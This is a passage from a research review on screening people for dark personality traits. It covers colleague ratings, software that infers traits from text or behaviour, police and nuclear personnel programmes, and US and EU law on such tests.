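The recruits' accuracy also depended on how many of them rated each person. Oltmanns and Turkheimer found that any two peers agreed about as weakly as a peer and a self-report, but that averages across many peers were reliable. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* found that two informants' ratings of the same person correlated at only 0.29 to 0.35 on the Big Five. If two raters correlate at 0.30, the averages of two separate panels of five would correlate at about 0.68, and of two panels of ten at about 0.81. A single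 reference is therefore a poor guide, even when the referee is honest. But averaging only reduces errors that differ between raters, so the average rating from ten loyal friends can still be too favorable.

### Managers who present well and perform badly

The best-known study of psychopathy among managers also relied on what colleagues saw. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) studied 203 people whom seven US companies had picked for management development programmes. Most were already managers, including 51 vice presidents and 21 presidents or chief executives. Another 45 had no staff but seemed to have potential.

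Paul Babiak, a consultant to the companies, scored everyone on the PCL-R. He based the scores on his meetings with each person, observations of them at work, and conversations with their bosses, peers and subordinates. He left out two items, on revoked conditional release and varied crimes, and scaled the other 18 up to the usual 40 points.

The average score was only 3.6, and 80% of the managers scored 3 or less. But eight (3.9%) reached the usual cutoff of 30. After conversion to the screening version's scale, 5.9% of the managers had a score that suggests possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of a community sample.

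Babiak's team then compared the scores with company records, which were available for 130 to 140 of the managers. Five to ten colleagues had anonymously rated each manager's skills, and most managers also had a performance appraisal written by their immediate boss.

| Company rating | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
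| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Managers with higher psychopathy scores came across as better communicators and thinkers, but colleagues rated them worse at handling people and sharing credit, and bosses rated their work lower. The managers had usually chosen their own raters, so even friendly raters can be critical when their answers are anonymous and used mainly for training.

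The companies did not always act on what colleagues told them. Psychopathy was unrelated to a manager's rank or to whether the company considered them a future leader. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice presidents and two were directors. Two high scorers were on probationary review, one for conflict with his boss and one for poor technical work, and both had started legal action against their employers. Babiak and colleagues suggest that once executives believe someone is a future leader, bad reviews rarely change their minds. Executives may mistake grandiosity for confidence, or a lack of realistic goals for vision.

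The companies' selection of participants left out anyone whose bad reviews had already kept them off the programme, so the study can't show how often colleagues' warnings work. It also doesn't show that 4% of managers are psychopathic, because the participants were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, eight cases out of 203 would be compatible with a true figure of anywhere from 2% to nearly 8%.

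The correlations may also be too high. Babiak and colleagues say that the PCL-R scores were independent of the company ratings, but Babiak had talked to the managers' colleagues before he scored the managers. If a colleague told him that a manager stole credit and then rated the same manager as a poor team player, that colleague's opinion affected both measures. No second assessor checked Babiak's scores, although he discussed some of them with Hare.

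The eight highest scores are surprising, since it should be hard for a controlled, successful executive to reach 30. Leaving out the two criminal items explains part of this, but a scaled score of 30 still requires 27 of the 36 available points, including at least seven for impulsive or antisocial conduct. These managers may have been that reckless, or a strong overall impression may have influenced how Babiak scored every item. The latter would also explain why the average correlation between items was as high as 0.59.

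### A questionnaire for colleagues

The B-Scan 360 asks people to describe a co-worker, employee or supervisor on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits at work. Few employers could have a psychologist observe each candidate for months instead. *B-Scan 360 Long Form* (Babiak and Mathieu, 2025) tested a new version in two online studies. Its 15 narrow traits fitted the four groups in the PCL-R (interpersonal style, emotion, lifestyle and antisocial behaviour). Supervisors with high scores also came across as less agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable.

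These results show the questionnaire is coherent, but they don't show that it can identify dangerous managers. If the same employees rated both the supervisor's psychopathy and their other traits, anyone with a grudge could have marked the supervisor down on everything. Online volunteers also had no promotion to influence and no boss who might find out what they had written. Babiak and Mathieu call the test promising and say its validity needs more research. *Validating the B-Scan Self* tested a self-report version on online workers, but a candidate could fake it like any other questionnaire.

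### Do bosses, peers and subordinates see different people?

An ambitious person has good reason to treat a boss better than a junior colleague, so subordinates might notice dark traits first. There is little direct evidence for this. The leaders in Rico-Bordera and colleagues' meta-analysis were rated only by subordinates, and Babiak and colleagues used one combined score for each skill. Babiak and colleagues also found that immediate bosses gave the more psychopathic managers worse appraisals, which is evidence against the idea that bosses are easily fooled. The executives who decided on promotions seem to have overlooked the problems, and they may have worked less closely with the managers.

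A combined score can hide such differences. Suppose a manager treats eight colleagues well and bullies two junior ones. If the eight rate the manager 5 out of 5 for respect and the two give a 1, the average is 4.2, which looks like a strength. An assessor who sees the juniors' ratings separately would notice the problem, but the manager might then work out who gave the low ratings.

### What happens when ratings have consequences

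In ordinary 360-degree feedback, leaders rate their own skills, and their peers, subordinates and bosses rate them too. Furr, Jeong and colleagues (2026), who tested a new scoring method on nearly 17,000 leaders and 150,000 raters, describe this feedback as a tool for developing leaders. When it is used that way, raters have some reason to be honest, because criticism may help a colleague improve and nobody loses a job over it. Using the same ratings for promotion changes what raters stand to gain or lose.

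In 2013, the US Congress ordered a study of whether the armed forces should use these ratings in their personnel system. The think tank RAND carried it out, and Military Times' *Study pans use of 360 degree reviews* (2015) reports that the people RAND consulted were "overwhelmingly against" using them for evaluation. RAND recommended that only the person rated see the results. According to RAND's *360-Degree Assessments*, the study used interviews, policy documents and earlier research, so it did not test how much ratings change when a promotion depends on them.

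The US State Department has used 360-degree reviews to help fill certain posts. AFSA's *The State Department Needs to Reevaluate Its Use of 360-Degree Reviews* objects that anonymous critics can damage a career without having to support their claims. It adds that former subordinates may still resent an unpopular decision years later because they never knew the reasons for it. In one bureau, candidates could read the comments but not discuss them until the posts had been filled. AFSA represents American diplomats, so it has an interest in protecting those under review, but any candidate risks being falsely accused.

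Candidates, however, usually name referees who like them, and people describe those they like more favourably. Even widely disliked people can usually find a few admirers. When instructed to fake, Walker and MacCann's students did so about as much for a friend as for themselves on most scales, and real informants may do the same without instructions. *The persnickety pervasiveness of rating enhancement* found that informants favoured desirable descriptions even more than people did when describing themselves.

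Fear inflates ratings much as loyalty does. A subordinate who expects a vindictive manager to win the promotion has a strong reason to give top marks, and the more vindictive the manager, the stronger the reason. A screen could therefore work worst on the people it most needs to catch. Rivals have a reason to give low marks, particularly if they want the same post. Colleagues can also agree to praise each other or to attack someone they want to remove. Manipulative candidates may be more willing than others to arrange either.

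### Safeguards

When the assessor picks the raters, the candidate loses the simplest way to influence the result. The research on recruits offers some support for this approach, because whole groups judged each other and their reports predicted early discharge. But those recruits were not deciding anyone's promotion, and no experiment reviewed here compares raters chosen by the assessor with raters chosen by the candidate when a real job is at stake. An assessor who avoids close friends may also lose the people who know the candidate best. One compromise is to contact everyone who reported to the candidate during a set period, including people who have left, so that neither the assessor nor the candidate can choose the raters.

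Former subordinates have seen how the candidate uses authority, and they have less to fear than current ones. But AFSA's complaint about old grudges applies particularly to them, and they may still need a reference from the candidate or work in the same small industry. Asking several people who worked for the candidate at different times would help, because a pattern across three teams is harder to blame on one unpopular decision.

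Anonymity probably makes it easier for raters to criticize a candidate. The harsh ratings in Babiak and colleagues' study suggest this, though the study had no comparison group of named raters. Anonymity works poorly in a team of three, where the candidate can guess who wrote what, and it also protects raters who lie. An assessor could instead know who the raters are but keep their names from the candidate. The assessor could then ask follow-up questions and check whether several critics are friends repeating one story.

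Specific questions help with that check. A rater can give someone 4 out of 5 for integrity without thinking of any particular event. If the question is instead "Have you seen this person humiliate a junior colleague in front of others?" and the rater says yes, the assessor can ask when it happened and who else was there. Research on references generally finds that highly structured forms predict later performance better than free-form ones, largely because they limit undeserved praise. That research concerns ordinary job performance, so it offers only indirect support for using such questions to detect dark traits. A loyal friend can also lie and answer no.

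Statistical methods can limit the influence of a small clique. Suppose ten colleagues would each honestly give a candidate 2 out of 5, but three of them agree to give 5. The average rises to 2.9, while the median, the middle score, stays at 2. But the median would also have hidden the ratings from the two bullied juniors, because the manager's median score was 5. So an assessor can't safely discard unusual ratings, whether very good or very bad, without finding out what those raters saw.

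## Can software infer dark traits from language and behaviour?

Colleagues may distort their ratings out of loyalty, fear or rivalry. Some researchers hope to avoid this by using software to estimate dark traits from what people have written or done, such as social media posts or choices in a laboratory task. So far the estimates have been weak, even for volunteers with nothing at stake. Most also depend on the self-report questionnaires that researchers hope to replace.

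### How researchers build and test a model

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. Researchers collect text or behaviour from volunteers, such as each person's 15 latest Facebook posts.
2. The volunteers complete a dark trait questionnaire. Their scores become the labels, the answers that the model should reproduce.
3. Software turns each person's text into numbers, called features, such as the share of swear words or the average length of a sentence.
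4. An algorithm looks for the combination of features that best matches the labels. This step is called training.
5. The researchers apply the trained model to people they left out of the training, and compare its predictions with those people's questionnaire scores.

Without the last step, a model can look much more accurate than it is. Given hundreds of features and only a few hundred people, an algorithm will always find some combination that fits by chance. If three of the most psychopathic volunteers happen to write about fishing, the model may treat fishing as a sign of psychopathy and so predict poorly for new people.

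Even a test on new people means little without a simple baseline. In one experiment described below, software guessed the writer's gender correctly 70% of the time. But 64% of the writers were men, so guessing "male" every time would have done almost as well. This problem is worse for rare traits. If 5% of candidates have a trait, a program that clears everyone is right about 95% of them but fails to identify anyone who has the trait.

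A more serious problem is that people can conceal dark traits on the questionnaire that supplies the labels. Random errors in the scores mostly make a pattern harder to find, but concealment trains the model on the wrong pattern. Suppose 100 people in a sample have strong dark traits and 40 of them deny it. The model then learns to treat the writing of those 40 as typical of people without dark traits. If it reproduced the labels perfectly, it would clear all 40. Testing it on new people would not expose the mistake, because their labels come from the same questionnaire.

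The method could still work better than a faked questionnaire, provided that people's writing reveals enough about their dark traits. Volunteers in confidential research have less reason to lie than applicants do, so their labels may be fairly good. An employer could then apply the model to something an applicant wrote years before wanting the job.

### What people write online

Researchers began trying to predict dark traits from tweets around 2012. *Too good to be true?* (van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill, 2020) describes an early attempt in which some word categories correlated with personality, but the models predicted users' Big Five and Dark Triad scores poorly. In 2016, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Carpenter and colleagues combined the text of tweets with profile pictures and the way people used Twitter. Their best model's predictions correlated at 0.25 with questionnaire scores.

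At that level, someone whose predicted score is in the upper half has a 58% chance of scoring in the upper half on the questionnaire. If an employer flagged the 50 people out of 1,000 with the highest predicted scores, only about six of them would be among the 50 with the highest questionnaire scores, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Picking 50 people at random would find two or three of those top scorers.

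In 2020, van der Vegt and colleagues tested whether abusive writing reveals more about dark traits than other writing does. They asked 789 British adults to write about 120 words on whatever they were thinking, and about 120 more attacking their least favourite politician as offensively as they liked. The participants also completed the Short Dark Triad questionnaire. The researchers trained models on 80% of the sample and tested them on the rest. They tried eight sets of features, from a simple word count to BERT, a language model that takes each word's context into account.

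The predictions of dark traits missed by about 7 points on average, on scales that run from 9 to 63. Most people score well away from the extremes, and if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 points, guessing the average for everyone without reading the text would also miss by about 7 points. In the experiment, a model that used only the number of words often beat the more elaborate ones. The abusive texts were hardly more useful than the neutral ones.

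The word categories help explain why. Of the 89 categories, psychopathy was significantly related to only one, the use of sexual words in abusive writing, with a correlation of 0.15. Machiavellianism and narcissism were not significantly related to any. Because the researchers ran so many tests, they used a strict threshold that would have excluded real correlations below about 0.14. But a model needs many such weak signals to predict much about one person.

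StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You’re a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) describes a more recent study, in which Maxim Leberecht and colleagues compared seven machine learning methods on Facebook posts by 266 people, with self-reports as labels. Each method used 144 features, including age and gender. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, came closest to the questionnaire scores on all three traits and clearly beat the other methods in 15 of 18 comparisons.

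This comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show how accurate the best one is, since the researchers caution that their error figures are meaningful only relative to one another. One of the methods it beat was ordinary linear regression, which is not hard to outperform here because it easily fits chance patterns when it has 144 features and so few people. The predictions of Machiavellianism also relied more on age and gender than on any type of language. An employer who used such a model would be marking candidates up or down partly for their age and gender, whatever they had written.

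### The gap between admitted and observed behaviour

In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2026) first checked whether Reddit comments contain any obvious sign of dark traits, rather than training a model to predict them. They recruited American Reddit users through a website for paid online tasks, and 331 agreed to link their accounts. After the researchers removed people who had written too little or answered carelessly, 114 remained, with 56,892 comments between them.

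One scale in the questionnaire measured "successful psychopathy", which combines callousness and strategic deceit with low impulsivity. This profile is close to that of the patient schemer whom other screens tend to miss. Other scales measured grandiose entitlement, sadistic cruelty and "entitlement rage", meaning anger at not getting the recognition one expects.

The researchers compared these scores with how often people said they wrote uncivil comments. They also applied three formulas that other researchers had developed to estimate the Dark Triad from word categories. The table shows the correlations.

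| Questionnaire scale | Admitted incivility | Psychopathy formula | Machiavellianism formula | Narcissism formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| Grandiose entitlement | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sadistic cruelty | 0.23 | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Entitlement rage | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

No correlation with the formulas was significant after correction for the number of tests. The formulas may have failed partly because they define the traits differently. The psychopathy formula, for example, is closer to impulsive psychopathy than to the calculating kind.

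The researchers also used software to rate how toxic each comment was, meaning how insulting, threatening or obscene. No dark trait was significantly related to the toxicity of people's comments or to any of the other language features. But people who admitted to incivility did write more toxic comments, so their admissions were partly accurate.

As with integrity tests, candour may explain part of the gap between admitted and observed behaviour. Alternatively, dark traits may show up in ways that the software does not measure. For example, a manipulative person can write polite public comments while sending threats in private messages.

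The sample was too small to rule out a weak link. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.31, so it could easily have missed one of 0.25, which the 2016 Twitter model reached. A trained model might also combine signals that are too weak to detect individually.

Large language models might find subtler patterns than word counts do. Cerulli and colleagues' review of this research describes mixed results. General-purpose models seem to pick up some aspects of personality, but they do poorly on text that wasn't collected to assess personality, the kind an employer would find online. Nearly all the research also concerns ordinary traits such as extraversion. Newer models may do better, but errors in questionnaire scores will still affect even a more capable model if it is trained or tested on them.

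Researchers can avoid questionnaires by starting with people whose conduct is already known. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a study that measured how close texts were in meaning to words such as "narcissism" and "paranoia". When the researchers ranked six texts by school shooters among 6,056 neutral ones, all six fell within the top 3%. That is an impressive concentration, but the top 3% contains about 180 texts, so about 175 of them were neutral. The result also doesn't establish that the method measures narcissism, since a school shooter's writing may differ from neutral writing in many other ways.

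### Jokes, unpleasant pictures and head movements

Indirect measures infer a trait from people's reactions or choices without asking them to describe themselves. The conditional reasoning tests discussed earlier are one example, and researchers have recently tried using humour as another.

*Machine-learning models can detect elevated psychopathy and sadism* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an experiment by Liubov Glinkina, Ertine Doptan and Vladimir Kosonogov. They started with 650 memes, cartoons and absurd pictures from the internet. Nine judges with training in psychology rated a shortlist of 500, and the researchers kept 71 on which the judges agreed, ranging from gentle to cruel. The researchers then asked 200 Russian speakers to rate how funny and how cruel each picture was, and to say whether the joke was aimed at its creator or at other people. The participants also completed the Short Dark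 Tetrad, which supplied the labels for the models.

The models could use these ratings to identify people with elevated psychopathy and sadism and, to a lesser degree, narcissism, but not Machiavellianism. This fits a theory that people laugh at things that break a rule but seem harmless. Someone high in sadism may see more cruelty as harmless and so find it funnier. Machiavellians have no particular reason to enjoy a cruel joke, so the method may miss the people who would be most careful with their answers on a questionnaire.

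Rosenbusch and Visser (2023), in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, found that knowing people's psychological traits hardly helped to predict which jokes they would find funny. This is a reason for caution, but it does not contradict the Russian result, because many weak correlations can combine into a stronger one. If each picture's rating correlated at 0.10 with sadism and at 0.10 with every other rating, the average of all 71 ratings would correlate at about 0.30 with sadism. But a sample of 200 contains few people with very high scores. If a fifth of the participants counted as high on a trait, and the researchers tested the model on a fifth of the sample, the test would include only about eight such people.

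Glinkina told Dolan that the team wanted a measure that gets around dishonest answers, because people high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism are motivated to look good. However, the labels came from the kind of questionnaire the team distrusts, and the participants had no reason to hide what amused them. A job applicant asked to rate a cruel cartoon can easily guess that "extremely funny" is the wrong answer. The researchers present the method as a possible research tool, not a finished test.

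Another task measures how many points it takes to get people to choose unpleasant images. In an experiment in *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, people who scored higher on everyday sadism chose these images for fewer points, even after the researchers controlled for the Dark Triad. Machiavellianism and narcissism were unrelated to these choices. A candidate could fake this task too, by turning down the unpleasant images and losing a few points.

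People might find it harder to fake their behaviour on video, because they don't control every movement. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a study that used software to track the heads of 507 male prisoners during filmed interviews of one to four hours. Men with higher psychopathy scores moved their heads less. The scores were better than in most of this research, because the researchers based them on the interviews, using a standard diagnostic tool, instead of on a questionnaire. But the software analysed the same interviews. If an unusually still prisoner struck the interviewer as cold, his stillness could have raised his score, and the software would then be partly predicting the interviewer's impression.

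An average difference between groups of prisoners is also not enough to classify individual candidates. A person may sit still because of nerves, a stiff neck or coaching for the interview. Anyone who wanted to use head movement in hiring would first have to find out how many ordinary candidates it would flag.

### Executives' speeches, letters and signatures

Chief executives rarely complete personality tests for researchers, but they leave a long public record. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of narcissism in their speeches, letters to shareholders and the size of their signatures. The advantage of these sources is that most executives produced them without expecting anyone to assess their personality.

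It is often unclear, though, whose personality a speech or letter reflects. Staff may draft it, lawyers may remove anything risky, and the executive may change only a few words. The text can still carry some information about the executive, since a narcissist may insist on a flattering draft, but a modest executive with a boastful speechwriter could get the same score. One check would be to compare scores before and after a speechwriter leaves while the executive stays. If the score changes sharply, it probably reflected the speechwriter. Unscripted answers to journalists or in court are safer evidence, although executives rehearse those too.

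Van der Vegt and colleagues found no significant correlation between narcissism and the use of "I" and similar words when participants wrote down their thoughts, even though narcissists might seem likely to talk about themselves more. Use of these words did correlate at 0.20 with emotionality, a HEXACO trait that includes anxiety and the need for support. The participants were ordinary adults, not executives, but an employer who counted pronouns to detect narcissism might well end up screening out anxious people.

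Executives usually write their own signatures, but a signature's size may also depend on the space on the page, the length of the name or a habit from school, and an executive who learned that someone was measuring it could sign smaller. To validate any of these measures, researchers would need independent evidence of the executives' personalities, such as confidential ratings from many people who have worked for them. Checking one public source against another would not be enough, because the same public relations team may have shaped both.

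### When candidates know that software will assess them

None of the text studies above tested people who were trying to hide their traits from the software, so what follows is largely conjecture. The best clue comes from the experiment on abusive writing, in which the same people's language differed in 60 of 89 word categories depending on whether they were writing down their thoughts or attacking a politician. They used roughly twice as many abusive words when attacking. Psychopathy was related to only one category. A simple instruction therefore changed people's writing far more than their dark traits did, which suggests that candidates could sound warm and modest if they wanted to.

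Editing an online history takes even less skill. Suppose a candidate has written 500 comments, 20 of which mock or threaten people. Deleting those 20 would take an evening and leave 480 harmless comments for the software to analyse. Leberecht and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses such a tool should ask permission first, which is fair to candidates but gives them time to delete posts. An employer could search archives for deleted posts, where the law allows it. But many people post under a false name or not at all, and treating a missing history as suspicious would penalise those who value their privacy.

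Candidates can also submit text they did not write. People have long paid others to polish application letters, and chatbots now do it for almost nothing. The language models that Popa and colleagues tested adjusted their answers to suit a job, but they chose from set responses, so the experiment didn't test whether a chatbot's letter would get past software that looks for dark traits. Such a letter would probably reflect mostly the chatbot's usual style and the job advertisement. Software that detects chatbot text would not solve the problem, because many honest candidates use chatbots too.

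An employer could ask candidates to write by hand under supervision. That would keep them from using ghostwriters or chatbots, but they would still know their writing would be assessed. Text from before the application, such as old work emails, is harder to fake, but a new employer will seldom have access to it, and reading it would intrude on the privacy of everyone who replied.

Researchers could test much of this by telling half of a group of real applicants that software will analyse their writing and telling the other half only afterwards. They could then compare how well the software's predictions match later reports from colleagues and records of misconduct in each group. Using those outcomes instead of questionnaire scores would also show whether the software identifies dangerous people or only people who answer questionnaires candidly.

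## How do police forces and nuclear sites screen staff, and what does the law allow?

Police forces and nuclear sites have to decide now whom to trust with a gun, a reactor or a warhead, so they combine questionnaires, interviews, records and reports from colleagues, all of which are imperfect. Most people they screen are ordinary staff with limited power over others.

### Police candidates

A national survey quoted in Palo Alto University's *Fit to wear the badge?* found that 72% of American police departments require a psychological evaluation, as do 98% of those serving at least 25,000 residents. The psychologist usually gives written tests, interviews the candidate and considers background check findings, such as arrests or dismissals.

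The most common tests are versions of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire first developed to help diagnose mental disorders. In a 2016 survey, police psychologists reported using the MMPI-2-RF in over 44% of evaluations, the older MMPI-2 in 37%, and the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), which measures normal personality, in more than 42%.

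Candidates for police and other public safety jobs report fewer problems on the MMPI than the general population does, and their scores vary less. Some may be more stable than average, but faking would produce the same pattern. One way to address this is to compare candidates with each other, as in the *MMPI-3 Police Candidate Interpretive Report*, a sample report from the test's publisher, Pearson, which shows each score beside those of 1,924 police candidates. A score that is normal for the public may be high for a candidate. But a candidate who fakes as well as the others do will still look average.

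Defensive answers may be a warning sign. *Identification of a Pre-Employment Psychological Evaluation* examined two of the MMPI-2's validity scales. The K scale measures defensiveness. The F scale counts answers that few people give, so a very low score can mean that a candidate is denying even minor oddities. The general population averages about 50 on both scales, with a standard deviation of 10. Candidates who scored at least 55 on K or at most 40 on F were more likely to receive a later complaint about excessive force or racial bias. A second sample showed the same link, but it was weaker.

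These cutoffs also flagged many officers who never received such a complaint. If K scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the general population would score 55 or more, and police candidates tend to be more defensive than average. Low cutoffs are therefore a more likely cause of the poor specificity than the rarity of complaints, which the researchers suggest, because rarity alone does not lower specificity. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since an officer who makes many arrests may attract more of them than a colleague at a desk.

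Other scores predict later problems to some extent. Palo Alto University describes research in which the MMPI-2-RF and the CPI each added to what the other predicted. Across several outcomes, such as how officers got on with citizens, the second test explained at most a further 12% of the differences between officers. A single test that explained 12% would have a correlation of about 0.35 with the outcome.

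In *Incremental Validity of the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire* (2022), the questionnaire, another test of normal personality, improved on the MMPI-2-RF's predictions for 17 of 19 variables. The data included later outcomes for 397 candidates who became officers. A test for disorders could easily miss dark traits in mentally healthy people, so a test of normal personality may help. But as in the study of military recruits, a manipulative officer who stays out of trouble would count as a success.

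### Two nuclear programmes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates access to nuclear power plants. As of July 2026, its *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covered anyone who could enter protected areas without an escort or affect the plant's safety by computer.

The armed forces have a separate Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for people who handle, guard or command nuclear weapons. Its manual is the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), as amended in 2022. The table compares the two.

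| | Power plant access | Military PRP |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The plant's reviewing official | A certifying official, subject to review |
| Psychological test | Everyone | No standard test |
| Interview | With a psychologist, if test scores raise concerns or the job is critical | With the certifying official, for everyone |
| Duty to report | Colleagues' worrying behaviour and one's own arrests | Anything about oneself or colleagues that may affect reliability |
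| Rechecks | Criminal and credit records every five years, or three for critical jobs, which also require a new psychological assessment every five | A new security investigation every five years |
| Removal | Access stops while the official investigates a serious doubt | Suspension for up to three months, extendable to a year, or decertification |

The power plant rules limit candidates' control over what others say about them. The operator must question every employer from the past year and the main ones from the two years before that. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the operator must find another source. Close relatives and housemates can't act as references. Plants also share information about people they have refused access.

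The psychological test is a weaker safeguard. Unless the job is critical, a candidate with unremarkable scores does not have to see a psychologist, so someone who fakes the test well can also avoid the interview.

The PRP relies more on the certifying official's judgement. Medical staff review each candidate's health records and can arrange a mental health consultation. People in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests. A similar programme for the Department of Energy's nuclear workers does require a psychological test. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, new entrants take the test and have a semi-structured interview, then repeat the test every three years.

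Both programmes continue to monitor people after admitting them. This is probably their main advantage over a one-off test, because keeping up an act in front of colleagues for years is harder than faking a questionnaire for an hour. Power plant workers must pass an exam on recognising dangerous behaviour and normally take refresher training every year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed relaxing some of these rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) would end repeat credit checks, which the NRC considers less useful than criminal record updates and observation by colleagues. It would also drop the annual review for workers whose supervisors see them often. Some plants would no longer need psychological assessments or full training in observation. To qualify, an operator would have to show that saboteurs could not cause serious damage even if no guard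 or worker intervened.

The NRC is also retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorization and fitness for duty and moving their most important parts into broader procedures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

### Do the nuclear programmes stop dangerous people?

The published removal figures are old. An average of 112,000 people a year were in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) from 1975 to 1984, according to *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986). The military decertified 51,199 of them over the decade, or nearly 5% a year. Drug abuse accounted for 33% of these removals, alcohol abuse for 9%, and psychological, behavioural or physical problems for 22%. GAO, Congress's audit agency, puts permanent decertifications at under 4% a year in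 *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). The programme had about 66,500 members in 1990, so that would be fewer than 2,700 people.

A high removal rate could mean that the programme finds unreliable people quickly or that it admits too many of them. Abrams leaned towards the second and suspected that officials might catch only the most obviously unstable or unlucky people. He knew of no independent evaluation. A Defense Department spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

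Some dangerous people got through. John Walker, who led a ring that sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968, had been in the PRP. GAO describes another member whose peers knew that he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem with killing. Nobody told his PRP supervisors, and he killed three people and then himself. In a separate case, a serviceman killed himself on guard duty after discussing suicide with colleagues, who thought he was joking.

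A senior official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to problems. The rules now require such reports, which they did not then, but loyalty or fear may still stop people from making them. Commanders may also ignore problems they know about. Abrams describes an Air Force major who in 1969 kept three men on nuclear security work despite their dangerous psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff.

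These failures don't show how often the programmes succeed, because nobody finds out what a person who was turned away would have done. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This makes insiders a serious threat, but it doesn't show how many others screening stopped or deterred. Nothing published here shows that either programme reliably stops dangerous people.

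The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* warns against relying on any single measure, such as background checks. The military also limits what one person can do. When Abrams wrote, launching a land-based intercontinental missile required four officers in two separate control centres, even after an authorisation code had arrived. This kind of rule reduces the damage a dangerous officer can do if screening misses them, unless they can persuade the others.

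### What the screens look for, and what they miss

Police evaluations and the nuclear programmes screen for many of the same things. The MMPI covers mental illness and some antisocial tendencies, and background checks cover crime and trouble at work. The nuclear programmes add regular checks for signs of unreliability, such as drug use, debt or a change in behaviour.

The PRP manual comes closest to covering dark traits. It directs officials to consider deliberate lies, patterns of dishonesty or rule-breaking, and aggressive or antisocial behaviour. These criteria could catch a manipulator who has left evidence. But the manual has no criterion for wanting power over others, taking credit for their work or quietly turning colleagues against each other. A Machiavellian who is sober, solvent and punctual could pass every check and show the "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" that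 the manual requires.

This gap may be acceptable for a guard or reactor operator, whose job offers little chance to gain power, but it matters more for the people in charge. Power plants must vet the officials who decide on access, but the PRP's reviewing officials, who approve decertifications, do not have to be in the programme themselves. Under the manual, a certifying official's loss of confidence in someone is also enough to justify removing them. A manipulative official could use this against a subordinate who had reported them, although the reviewing official would still have to agree.

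### American law on personality tests

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from requiring a medical examination before they make a job offer. After an offer, they can require one if everyone entering the same type of job has to take it. A police force can therefore give the MMPI after making a conditional offer. If the results lead it to reject someone because of a disability, it must show that its reasons are job-related and necessary.

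Whether a personality test counts as medical depends partly on what it measures. Under guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA, tests designed to identify a mental disorder are generally medical, while tests of honesty, preferences and habits are not. This comes from a court's summary of the guidance, quoted by PLANSPONSOR, a news site on employee benefits.

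The Seventh Circuit applied this guidance in *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006) explains that Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances, required employees who wanted promotion to take nine tests. One used MMPI questions. A lower court had decided that this test was not a medical examination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but the Seventh Circuit disagreed. The MMPI measures traits such as depression and paranoia, and high scores can help diagnose a disorder.

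The court ruled against the test even though the company had used the MMPI only to measure personality. *Personality Tests in Jeopardy* describes how earlier courts had paid more attention to who gave and interpreted a test and whether the setting was medical. *Karraker* binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), from the Michigan law journal MTTLR, describes a split with the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven other states.

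Under the *Karraker* approach, an American employer could probably give the Short Dark Tetrad to every applicant, since it measures ordinary differences in personality. A psychologist's PCL-R assessment looks much more like a medical examination and would probably have to wait until after a job offer. Employers may therefore be limited to the tests that are easiest to fake until they have made an offer.

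### European rules on hiring software

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates too, but only when the software uses biometric data, such as faces or voices. An employer could not use a camera and AI to judge whether a cruel cartoon amused a candidate. Asking the candidate to rate the cartoon would not break this ban, nor would using software to estimate narcissism from old emails.

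Such software would still be subject to other rules. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) lists tools for recruitment, candidate selection, performance evaluation and promotion among those the Act classes as high-risk. Developers of these tools will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to oversee the tools and tell candidates when they use the tools to help make decisions.

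These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. Data protection law, discrimination law and the ban on inferring emotions still apply in the meantime. The Act does not cover paper questionnaires scored by hand, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

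## How many would a screen catch, and how many would it wrongly flag?

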